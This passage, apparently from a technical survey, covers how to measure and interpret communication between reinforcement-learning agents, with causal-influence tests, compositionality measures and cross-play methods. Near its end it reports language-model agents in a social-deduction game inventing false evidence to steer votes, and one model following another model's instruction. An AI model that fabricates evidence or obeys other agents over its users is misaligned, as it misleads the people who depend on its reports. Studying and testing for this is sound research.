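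| Scout sends random messages, driver obeys them | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/4 |

In the second row, the scout's messages contain everything the driver needs but have no effect on its behavior. A designer who looked only at the messages would conclude that the team communicates perfectly.

The third row shows a false positive for instantaneous coordination. The message and the driver's choice agree on every run because both depend on the target, not because one causes the other. Lowe and colleagues list a high value as sufficient evidence of listening, but it is sufficient only if nothing else links the message to the action.

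In the fourth row, the scout adds the clock's reading, from 0 to 3, to the sector number and sends the remainder modulo 4. The driver subtracts the reading and always succeeds. Over many runs, each message occurs equally often with every sector, so both correlational measures are zero, even though the signalling measure would be 2 bits for any fixed clock reading. Lowe and colleagues give a similar example in which one agent truthfully announces its next action in a game whose payoffs change every round, and the other chooses the best reply. The best reply to a given announcement is sometimes action 1 and sometimes action 2, so instantaneous coordination averages zero even though the second agent listens every time.

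### Signals that nobody used

Lowe and colleagues found the pattern in the second row in trained agents. Two agents played a matrix game, in which each agent's reward depends on both agents' actions. Each agent saw both sets of payoffs. They sent one message each in turn, then acted simultaneously. When the payoffs stayed the same throughout training, the agents did not learn to communicate. In the main experiment, the program drew new payoffs every round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3.

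The messages now seemed meaningful, but inserting different ones hardly changed what the receiver did. With two actions per agent, speaker consistency was 0.187, compared with 0.001 for random messages, and one agent in a sample pair clearly announced its next action. The reported CIC, which measures how much messages affect the receiver's actions, has a minimum of ln *M* for *M* possible messages, whereas a corrected measure would have a minimum of zero. With four messages, the average CIC was 1.408, only 0.022 above the minimum of 1.386.

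Lowe and colleagues then retrained the agents under three changed conditions. In the scrambled condition, a random message replaced every real one before the receiver saw it, so no message could affect anything. In another, separate networks produced messages and actions. In the last, the layer that produced messages kept its random starting weights. The table gives speaker consistency in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and the share of ordinary games in which CIC was within 2% of its floor:

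| Actions per agent | Ordinary training | Scrambled messages | Separate networks | Untrained message layer | Games with almost no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0.028 | 0.171 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 0.510 | 0.487 | 0.124 | 0.428 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 0.541 | 0.597 | 0.020 | 0.686 | 99.9% |

Scrambling the messages left speaker consistency about the same, so higher rewards were not the reason the agents had learned to signal. Scrambling also had no noticeable effect on rewards. With two actions available, the agents earned 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.43 with real ones.

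The shared network caused this effect. Its last hidden layer must represent situations so that a linear action layer can separate those that call for different actions. The message layer is also linear and takes the same hidden layer as input, so its outputs tend to differ between those groups of situations too, even with random weights. Using separate networks for actions and messages removed most of the effect.

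The receivers also had little to gain from the messages. Lowe and colleagues trained small networks to predict an agent's action from what its opponent could see. Leaving out the message barely lowered the networks' accuracy, because the payoffs already provided most of the information needed to predict the action.

These agents had separate rewards and no hidden facts about the game, so the result does not show how often agents in cooperative teams send messages that their teammates ignore. Lowe and colleagues do not claim that this failure is common, but the mechanism is general. For example, a CommNet agent chooses its action from the same hidden state that it transmits, so its messages would show signalling whether or not any teammate used them.

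Researchers have been slow to change how they measure communication. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of 181 publications, found that they use speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination less often than measures of meaning, and called for more tests of the measures. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still measures listening by how much reward agents gain when communication is enabled, which does not separate listening from the other effects of having a channel.

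A designer can do better with five tests. The first four use the trained team as it is, and the last requires new training.

### Close the channel

The quickest test replaces every message with zeros and measures the return. If the return doesn't change, the team probably doesn't need its messages, at least in the situations tested. A drop is harder to interpret. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so the return can drop even if the missing messages contained nothing useful. For example, a driver that has never received an empty message might brake when it gets one. In a team with gates, an empty message may also have its own meaning, such as "sector 1".

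Weil and colleagues avoid the unfamiliar input by training agents to decide twice, once from their own observation and again after the messages arrive. They count how often an agent corrects a wrong first decision. A complete count would also include how often messages lead an agent to change a right decision to a wrong one.

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* shows how little this test can prove. On a six-by-six grid where both agents saw everything, setting all messages to 0 lowered the one-bit team's success rate from 89.4% to 88.6%. With limited vision, the rate fell from 31.89% to 30.26%. The paper treats the first drop as confirmation that the agents used their messages. But it reports no margin of error, and each condition would need about 12,000 test runs for a 0.8-point difference to reach twice its standard error. Also, 0 was one of the two messages the agents normally sent, so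 the test made every agent repeat a normal message rather than removing communication.

As further evidence, the study reports that one agent moved up 13.54% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.53% of the time after receiving a 1. The message may not have caused this difference, because both agents could see the goals, which may have determined both the message and the move, as in the third row of the scout's table.

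*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaced trained agents' messages with zeros and, separately, with random values. Performance dropped significantly both times. Together, the two drops are stronger evidence that the agents use their messages than either drop alone, though random values may also be unlike anything the agents received in training.

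### Shuffle messages between episodes

Shuffling solves most of that problem by giving the receiver a real message that the same sender produced in another episode, ideally at the same time step. The message looks normal but has no connection to the current situation. Wu and Xiao (2026) call this a yoked control in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*. Their agents hear an echo of their own messages, and the control replaces that echo with one from a different episode.

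Shuffling measures something different from closing the channel. Take the uneven target again, with probability 0.85 for sector 1 and 0.05 for each of the others. If the scout always names the sector, the driver succeeds every time, compared with 0.85 for the best silent driver. With shuffled messages, an obedient driver goes to the right sector with probability 0.85² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.73. Therefore

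value of the channel = 1 − 0.85 = 0.15 = (0.73 − 0.85) + (1 − 0.73) = −0.12 + 0.27.

The drop of 0.27 under shuffling overstates the channel's value because it includes the damage done by trusting false messages.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) splits the effect this way for language-model agents that pass each other internal states instead of text. On school mathematics problems, adding messages lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point. This small net change combined two effects, both distinguishable from zero. Messages from other problems lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and matching the message to the problem raised it again by 5.17 points. On harder problems, messages raised the larger model's accuracy by 10.00 points, but messages from other problems also raised it by 8.13 points.

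*Draft-KV* (2026) tests language models under the same three conditions: with the right message, with a message from another question, and with no message. The method also works for agents trained from scratch because it needs only recorded messages, but the figures do not carry over to them, since these language models learned from text before they communicated.

To control for computation, Zhang and Emu also had the receiver generate a message for itself. On the school problems, the smaller model did 2.00 points worse with the sender's message than with its own, a difference that could be due to chance. The content of the message helped, but there was no sign that it had to come from another agent. In CommNet, a comparable control would give each agent its own hidden vector in place of its teammates' average.

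When messages rarely vary, a shuffling test can fail to detect that an agent uses them. In the example with uneven odds, nearly three quarters of the shuffled messages still name the right sector. The designer should therefore report how often shuffling changed the message.

### Substitute single messages

To find out where messages matter, the designer can stop a run, save the receiver's observation and memory, and try each possible message in turn. This is how to compute CIC. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) counts how many alternative messages would change the receiver's action. In a working two-bit protocol, all three alternatives change the driver's choice. But suppose the driver goes to sector 1 after message 1 and to sector 2 after any other message. If it receives message 2, only one of the three alternatives would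 change its choice.

Predicting actions from messages cannot replace this test. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's action from the messages it received. The classifier would correctly predict every action of the driver that sees the target and ignores the scout.

A more precise version of the test changes the information the message is based on. In one task in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), one agent knows which of ten codes to report, while the other holds the list of codes. The experimenters swap an entry in the list and check whether the answer matches the false entry. A similar test would show the scout sector 2 when the target is in sector 3. If the driver then goes to sector 2, information has passed from the scout's observation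 to the driver's action.

Replacing one message at a time can miss the use of repeated information. If the scout sends the sector at every step and the driver remembers it, changing the fifth message may have no effect, although changing all five would. Some replacements also create combinations that never occur, such as a report of a clear road while the receiver can see a car on it. Averaging over all steps can also hide listening that occurs in only a few of them. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent's influence exceeded its own mean in fewer than 10% of time steps.

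### Follow the effects over several steps

Lowe and colleagues compute CIC only for the receiver's next action. If the driver must first follow the same long road to reach any sector, the scout's message doesn't affect the driver's actions until the junction, so one-step CIC is zero before then.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, developed a measure of delayed influence for actions, which a designer could also apply to messages. From one saved situation, a learned model of the environment simulates the future with the agent's real action and with several alternatives. Only that action differs at the start, and afterwards all agents follow their usual policies. The influence score is

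*c*ᵢ = Σₕ *w*ₕ × (1/(*N* − 1)) Σⱼ *d*ⱼ,ₕ,

where *d*ⱼ,ₕ is the average distance between teammate *j*'s real and alternative futures after *h* steps, *N* is the number of agents, and the weights *w*ₕ add up to 1. A designer with a simulator can rerun the situation itself instead of using a learned model. The reruns should use the same random numbers, because otherwise the futures drift apart by chance.

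A large difference between futures may be harmful. *MAGIC* gives the example of a predator that disrupts a teammate's route and lets the prey escape. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a language model that was asked for the current temperature. It chose the correct weather tool when working alone, but read the stored messages instead when another model told it to. This would count as success on every measure of listening. The test should therefore record the change in return as well as the change in behaviour.

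### Retrain without the channel

None of these tests measures how much the channel improves performance, because a team trained with messages may depend on them for things that a team trained without them would do by convention. Lowe and colleagues recommend training teams from scratch with and without the channel. Comparing the two estimates the value of communication directly, but it takes more computing time than the other tests and requires a strong team trained without messages.

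A third team helps to separate the effect of messages from the effect of network capacity. It has the full network and channel, but a program shuffles its messages throughout training, much as in the scrambled matrix games. If this team does as well as the one with real messages, the content of the messages adds nothing. If it does better than a silent team with a smaller network, the extra capacity may explain the gain. If closing the channel after training doesn't affect performance, but a team trained without the channel does worse, the channel probably helped the agents learn and they later stopped using it.

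### Influence as a training reward

Jaques and colleagues turned causal influence from a measurement into a goal. They added to agent *k*'s reward

*c*ₖ = Σⱼ KL(*p*(*a*ⱼ | *m*ₖ, *s*ⱼ) ‖ *p*(*a*ⱼ | *s*ⱼ)),

where *s*ⱼ is what agent *j* observes and the second distribution averages over the messages *k* could have sent. The divergence is large when the message moves *j* far from what it would otherwise have done. On average, the reward equals the mutual information between the message and the action in that situation.

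They tested the influence reward with five agents in two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and in Harvest, they stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Each agent had its own reward, so these were not Dec-POMDP teams, which share one reward. Agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more apples as a group for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the message policy only on influence, not on apples collected.

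Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages should be helpful, because the listener learns only from its own task reward and can ignore messages that don't help. They report that agents that were influenced more earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and seeds. But settings that make agents learn well could raise both influence and reward, so the correlation does not show that the messages caused the higher reward.

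Rewarding speakers for influence did not help in Eccles and colleagues' cooperative games, and the last row of the scout's table suggests why. Random messages in that row have two bits of influence as long as the driver obeys them, so the reward gives the scout no reason to send informative ones until the driver stops obeying, and by then the pair may be back in the deadlock.

Yu and colleagues try to exclude harmful influence by multiplying their influence score by a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the team's situation has just improved more than expected. Their method beat the leading earlier methods by an average of 26.9% on particle worlds and 10.1% on StarCraft maps. It rewards influence through actions, so its value for training messages is untested. Any team rewarded for influence also needs a different test of communication, because a high influence score may show only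 that the agents learned what they were rewarded for.

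## Interpreting messages and working with new partners

Agents that clearly use their messages can still fail with partners from outside the team. Chauhan and Bera's uncoupled teams, for example, succeeded in 98.0% of runs in self-play but 14.4% in cross-play. A new partner has to know what each symbol means, and so does a person who wants to check what the agents tell one another.

### Equally good codes

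With four equally likely sectors and two-bit messages, the scout and the driver have 24 codes that always succeed. All 24 earn the same reward, and permuting the four symbols turns any one into another. If training is equally likely to settle on each code, two separately trained pairs agree on every symbol with probability 1/24.

If the two pairs swap drivers, the second code can relate to the first in 24 ways. One matches on all four sectors, six match on two, eight on one and nine on none. On average the codes match on one sector in four, so the mixed team succeeds a quarter of the time, as often as a team without a channel. In the nine cases with no match it never succeeds, and the driver would do better to guess.

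A translation table fixes any of these mismatches, and building it takes only one recorded message per sector. But codes can differ in more than their labels, as do the two one-bit codes described earlier that each succeed half the time. In code A, 0 means sector 1 or 2, and the driver goes to sector 1 or 3. In code B, 0 means only sector 1, and the driver goes to sector 1 or 2.

A scout using code A and a driver using code B succeed a quarter of the time. Swapping 0 and 1 doesn't change this rate, because the two codes divide the sectors differently.

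Relabelling also fails when a symbol's meaning depends on context. If a scout shifts its code according to a clock that both agents can see, each symbol stands for every sector equally often. A new driver using any fixed translation table then succeeds 1/4 of the time, while a table with a separate column for each clock reading restores its success rate to 1. A translator has to know which other facts affect the meaning, and a learned code comes with no record of them.

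### Reading what agents send

Researchers often begin by grouping similar messages and checking what the senders had observed. In *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024) did this with three predators that search a five-by-five grid and send vectors of 256 numbers. They collected the vectors from 100 episodes, reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and ran a clustering algorithm. One cluster came from predators at position (0, 3) that could not see the prey. Its closest match in a list of English messages was "moving down from (0, 3)".

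The match is encouraging, but a search for the closest sentence would return one even if the vector were meaningless. The matched sentence also mentions a direction of movement, whereas Li and colleagues identified the cluster by position and view. Clusters are evidence only of positive signalling, since they would look the same if every receiver ignored the messages.

Decoders and decision trees have similar limits. A decoder, which is a network that learns to predict the sender's observation from its message, may extract details that the receiver never uses. A decision tree that imitates an agent gives a person a series of yes-or-no questions to follow, but it explains only the choices where the tree and the agent agree.

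Changing the messages gives a more reliable reading. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, examined a code for objects with two attributes, each with 100 possible values. The sender described an object in three symbols, and the receiver had to name both values. Measured by mutual information, the second symbol mainly indicated the second attribute and the third symbol the first attribute. To test this, the researchers took messages that the receiver had decoded correctly and shuffled the symbols in some positions across messages:

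| Change to the messages | First attribute correct | Second attribute correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only symbol 1 | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Keep only symbol 2 | 1% | 68% | 0% |
| Keep only symbol 3 | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| Shuffle only symbol 1 | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| Shuffle only symbol 2 | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| Shuffle only symbol 3 | 1% | 100% | 1% |

Shuffling symbol 1 made the receiver get at least one attribute wrong in 39% of messages, even though the symbol looks like noise on its own. The sender used only 96 different symbols in the second position and 98 in the third, too few to distinguish 100 values, and the first symbol resolved the ambiguous cases. A dictionary covering only symbols 2 and 3 would therefore look nearly complete but often mislead its reader.

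### Compositional codes

In a compositional code, the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Suppose the four sectors are the quarters of a map, and compare two codes:

| Sector | Code C | Code D |
|---|---|---|
| North-east | 00 | 00 |
| North-west | 01 | 01 |
| South-east | 10 | 11 |
| South-west | 11 | 10 |

In code C, the first bit always gives north or south and the second always gives east or west. In code D, a second bit of 1 means west after a 0 and east after a 1, so the second bit can't be read without the first. Both codes always succeed. Eight of the 24 perfect codes are compositional, like code C, so a pair that settles on a perfect code at random has a one-in-three chance of getting a compositional one, and the reward does not improve those odds.

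The usual measure is topographic similarity, which Lazaridou and Baroni define as the correlation, over all pairs of meanings, between how far apart the meanings are and how far apart their messages are. If the distance between meanings is the number of attributes that differ, and the distance between messages is the number of bits that differ, topographic similarity is 1 for code C and −0.5 for code D.

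Chaabouni and colleagues added a stricter measure, positional disentanglement, for codes in which each position describes one attribute:

posdis = (1/*L*) Σⱼ [I(*s*ⱼ ; *a*₁) − I(*s*ⱼ ; *a*₂)] / H(*s*ⱼ).

Here *L* is the message length, *s*ⱼ is the symbol in position *j*, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the attributes that *s*ⱼ carries the most and second-most information about. The score is 1 for code C and 0.5 for code D, whose second bit, on its own, carries no information about either attribute.

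Early findings differed on whether such codes arise on their own. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017) reported an abstract compositional language among agents that had not been exposed to human language. That same year, Kottur and colleagues found that most codes in their question-and-answer game earned nearly perfect rewards without being compositional or readable.

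In experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues, agents often learned to describe new combinations of features without a compositional code. Researchers had expected compositionality to appear because it helps with this task, for example by letting an agent that has learned from blue triangles and red circles describe a blue circle. The experiments held back 10% of the combinations during training. Agents learned to handle the missing combinations almost perfectly once the set of possible objects was large enough, which suggests that some earlier failures came from very small sets of objects. Among codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations, positional disentanglement, a measure of compositionality, ranged from 0.02 to 0.72.

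That range is good evidence that agents can generalise without a compositional code. There is weaker support for the claim that compositionality and generalisation are unrelated. Chaabouni and colleagues found a significant correlation in only 4 of 141 settings, but they usually trained ten pairs per setting, and with so few pairs a correlation had to be about 0.8 or more to count as significant. *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) later found that topographic similarity predicted generalisation better than validation accuracy did when the dataset was large enough.

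Topographic similarity also depends on the game. *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) found much higher topographic similarity when receivers picked an object out of a group than when they reconstructed it. *Emergent Communication* (2022) found that when agents described photographs, better generalisation did not go with higher topographic similarity. The measure requires a distance between meanings, and there is no obvious way to define one for photographs.

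Compositional codes have a clearer advantage with new partners. Chaabouni and colleagues froze senders whose codes generalised well and trained new receivers from scratch. Receivers with the original design learned faster from senders with higher positional disentanglement, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation was 0.35 for receivers with a different kind of network. Every new receiver had a full course of training with its sender, so the experiment measured how easily a partner can learn a code and didn't test whether it can understand one at first contact.

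People may also find some symbols easier to learn than others. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) found that human partners learned messages faster and better when the tokens came from learned prototypes than when they were arbitrary. Learned prototypes can place related tokens near one another.

### Training for strangers

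Designers can stop agents from relying on an arbitrary code, rather than translating the code after training. Cope and Schoots do this by interfering with the channel during training. Their game starts with a lesson in which a teacher and a student see three numbers one at a time, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. The teacher alone then sees one of the numbers again and sends a symbol, which the student must use to name the number.

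In ordinary self-play, the agents settle on a code during training and ignore the lesson. Cope and Schoots tried two ways to make the lesson necessary. **Channel permutation** draws a new rearrangement of the symbols for each episode and applies it to every message. **Message mutation** replaces individual symbols at random, so the teacher has to keep track of what the student received.

| Training | Accuracy with strangers |
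|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 0.39 |
| Channel permutation, all symbols | 0.96 |
| Message mutation, 30% of symbols | 0.98 |
| Message mutation, every symbol | 0.49 |

Guessing scores 0.33. Mutating every symbol worked badly because the program then supplied a distinct symbol for each number, so the teacher never learned to do so itself. Mutation also needed extra training signals that rewarded agents for following the code taught in the lesson. Permutation needed no such signals but took longer to train.

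The lesson is essential. If a program permuted the scout's symbols on every run and the driver had no lesson, the messages would carry no information and the team would succeed a quarter of the time. Now suppose that, before the hidden target appears, the driver sees *k* different sectors together with their symbols. It knows the answer if the target is in one of those sectors and otherwise guesses among the rest, so

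success = *k*/4 + ((4 − *k*)/4) × 1/(4 − *k*) = (*k* + 1)/4.

Three examples are enough for perfect success. The method therefore suits teams that can first observe some of the same things and exchange a few messages to set up a code.

Cope and Schoots describe permuting all the symbols as a form of other-play. In other-play, the designer lists the task's symmetries, meaning the relabellings that leave the task unchanged, and applies a random one to a partner during training. For the scout and the driver, the goal becomes

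maximise E_φ[ V(π_scout, φ(π_driver)) ],

where φ is a random symmetry. A code that works only under one labelling earns little, so the agents have to rely on differences that every partner can recognise. Take the uneven target, which is in sector 1 with probability 0.85. Strangers cannot agree on symbols for sectors 2, 3 and 4, but silence differs from every symbol. If silence means sector 1 and any symbol means "somewhere else", the driver succeeds with probability 0.85 + 0.15/3 = 0.90. That is better than the silence baseline of 0.85, though still short of the 1 that a pair with an agreed code would reach.

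Other-play protects agents only from mismatches caused by symmetries the designer has listed. For example, permuting the symbols would not reconcile codes A and B, because they group the sectors differently.

Another remedy is to train each agent with many partners. A receiver that meets several codes can learn to recognise which one its partner is using if each run offers some clues. Without clues, it can only learn the response that works best on average. If all the partners learn together, they may instead settle on one common code that agents outside the group still cannot understand. Cope and Schoots expect training in a league of agents to match their results, but point out that their methods need only two networks.

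### Borrowing a human language

Human language exists before training, so agents trained separately can use it to agree on the meaning of "north" without meeting. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) applied this idea to a game where a sender helps a receiver pick one of two images. The sender alternated between playing the game and learning the ordinary names of objects in pictures. Many of its symbols then matched those names, and the researchers tested the symbols by having people take the receiver's place.

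Li and colleagues' method, LangGround, extends the idea to agents that move and act. Copies of GPT-4 first play the task through a text interface. Their messages form a dataset *D* that pairs each observation and action with a sentence. The reinforcement learners, whose design resembles IC3Net's, then train on

*L* = *L*_RL + λ Σ [1 − cos(*c*, *D*(*o*, *a*))].

Here *L*_RL is the ordinary loss from reward, *c* is the agent's message vector, and *D*(*o*, *a*) is a vector representing the sentence that GPT-4 sent in the same situation. The second term is small when the two vectors point the same way. To translate a message into English, a program finds the sentence whose vector is closest to the message vector.

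Li and colleagues tested this on the predator game and on a rescue task in which three agents with different tools search five rooms for bombs. They then paired two trained agents with one GPT-4 agent that had not trained with them. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better, with standard deviations over 24 episodes:

| Team | Predators that see nearby cells | Predators that see only their own cell | Rescue |
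|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround only | 4.3 ± 1.2 | 10.9 ± 4.5 | 22.0 ± 4.2 |
| GPT-4 only | 6.8 ± 5.2 | 11.6 ± 5.3 | 15.9 ± 3.4 |
| LangGround with GPT-4 | 8.5 ± 5.8 | 15.5 ± 4.8 | 23.2 ± 10.6 |
| Autoencoder agents with GPT-4 | 10.3 ± 6.5 | 17.5 ± 4.6 | 20.3 ± 9.1 |
| Silent agents with GPT-4 | 10.6 ± 5.7 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 32.4 ± 13.5 |

The autoencoder agents, which use Lin and colleagues' method, are the most useful comparison because they had learned to coordinate, but GPT-4 had no way of knowing what their messages meant. LangGround did better than these agents in both predator games and worse in the rescue task. With 24 episodes per team, each difference is only about one to one and a half standard errors. The larger gap between LangGround and the silent agents may therefore come mostly from better actions rather than from messages that GPT-4 understood.

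The alignment also weakens when examples are scarce. On a ten-by-ten grid, Li and colleagues supplied sentences for only some situations and measured how closely messages in the others matched GPT-4's. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 when sentences covered 75% of situations, 0.30 at 50% and 0.19 at 25%. A program would still translate the poorly aligned messages into fluent English.

### Learning to describe and understand

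Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, have agents send actual words. They wrote a small language for each task and a program that describes any observation in it, such as by giving the direction of visible prey. Their agents, called LAMARL, learn three things at once:

1. They learn to act from reward, using MAPPO.
2. They learn to produce the program's description of what they see.
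3. They learn to represent descriptions and observations so that matching pairs are close together and mismatched pairs are far apart.

Across seven runs on each of five tasks, LAMARL agents had better final performance than silent agents and three kinds of agents that learned continuous messages, one of them modelled on LangGround. LAMARL also had the highest success rate in teams assembled from separate training runs, though its success rate fell moderately as the teams became more mixed. The success rate of the LangGround-style agents fell about as much as that of agents whose messages had no link to language. This suggests that aligning message vectors with sentences does not guarantee that unfamiliar partners can use the messages.

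To check whether words affected behaviour, Toquebiau and colleagues put agents in an empty arena and inserted messages reporting prey in each direction. The agents generally became more likely to move in the reported direction. The effect was less clear for "west", partly because these agents already tended to go left.

Better messages explain only part of LAMARL's advantage. In a predator game, agents that learned the language but could not communicate did better than silent agents that never learned it. Language lessons also helped agents that received perfect descriptions from the program. Learning to describe a scene apparently improved how the networks represented it. No variant combined these lessons with freely learned messages. Such a variant would have separated the benefit of the lessons from the benefit of sending words.

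### What readability costs

Readable messages can use little bandwidth. LangGround's 256-number messages take 8,192 bits per step at 32 bits per number, mostly because it sends vectors instead of words. LAMARL's messages averaged 1.19 words. With a vocabulary of 16 words, an average message would take less than five bits, compared with 64 bits for the two-number messages of the simplest competing method.

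*Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduced LangGround's messages to 32 bits by compressing them into discrete symbols before aligning them with GPT-4's sentences. In the rescue task, its agents finished in 14.9 steps on average, compared with 19.1 for LangGround, and their messages matched the reference sentences slightly better. A receiver still needs the network that interprets the symbols, and a human reader also needs the list of sentences.

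The cost in reward depends on the task. Du and colleagues varied the weight on matching GPT-4's language and measured the steps to finish:

| Weight on language | Predators that see nearby cells | Predators that see only their own cell | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.63 | 9.94 | 22.63 |
| 0.5 | 5.28 | 9.62 | 21.55 |
| 1 | 5.42 | 10.21 | 20.85 |

A heavy weight slowed the predators slightly but helped in the rescue task. Li and colleagues suggest that language can help because the sentences come from capable players, so matching them also teaches the agents how to act. Agents trained on reward alone do not get this help, so comparing them with language-trained agents can hide a real loss in performance from making messages readable.

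Another drawback is the design work. Toquebiau and colleagues had to decide which facts each task's language should describe. If they had left out something important, the agents would have had no words for it.

### Language models that learn to speak and listen

A language model already knows a human language, so training only has to teach it what is worth mentioning and what to believe. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied this using a version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms, and each sees only the room it is in. A fifth player, the imposter, tries to kill them. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote to eject someone. As long as the imposter's policy is fixed, the crewmates in effect face a cooperative task with private observations.

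Winning or losing says little about whether any one sentence was useful. Sarkar and colleagues therefore ask every living crewmate, before the discussion and after each message, whom it would vote for. The answers provide two training signals:

listening loss = −log π(*q* | *h*),  speaking reward = *B*_after − *B*_before.

Here *q* is the true imposter, *h* is the crewmate's history, and *B* is the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates assign to *q*. If three crewmates assign *q* probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 after it, the speaker earns 0.5. Computing the signals during training requires the imposter's identity, but running the trained agents does not.

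The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model won less than 20% of games. Crewmates trained with both signals won twice as often as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the listening loss, and the speaking reward added relatively little. After further rounds in which the imposter also learned, the crewmates won 51% to 56% of games, depending on the training run.

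The agents invented private conventions even though they knew English. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stayed silent and voted out the only player who spoke, the imposter. This won nearly every game at first but would fail against an imposter that knew the trick or with a crewmate that did not. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, a simple form of training with a different partner. They also penalised departures from the original model's language. When the penalty was too weak, the messages turned into random tokens.

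The trained crewmates learned to accuse suspects and cite evidence, but they often made the evidence up because the speaking reward depends only on whether the listeners come to suspect the right player. A false report that a player ran from a body gets the same reward as a true one if it changes the listeners' beliefs in the same way. A person reading the discussion would know whom the speaker accused but might be misled about what the speaker had seen.

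Designers need to test readable messages in the same way as unreadable ones. They can compare each claim with the sender's recorded observations, or change a fact in a message to see whether the receiver responds to the change. They can also paraphrase a sentence. If the team then does worse, the original wording may have carried information beyond its ordinary meaning.
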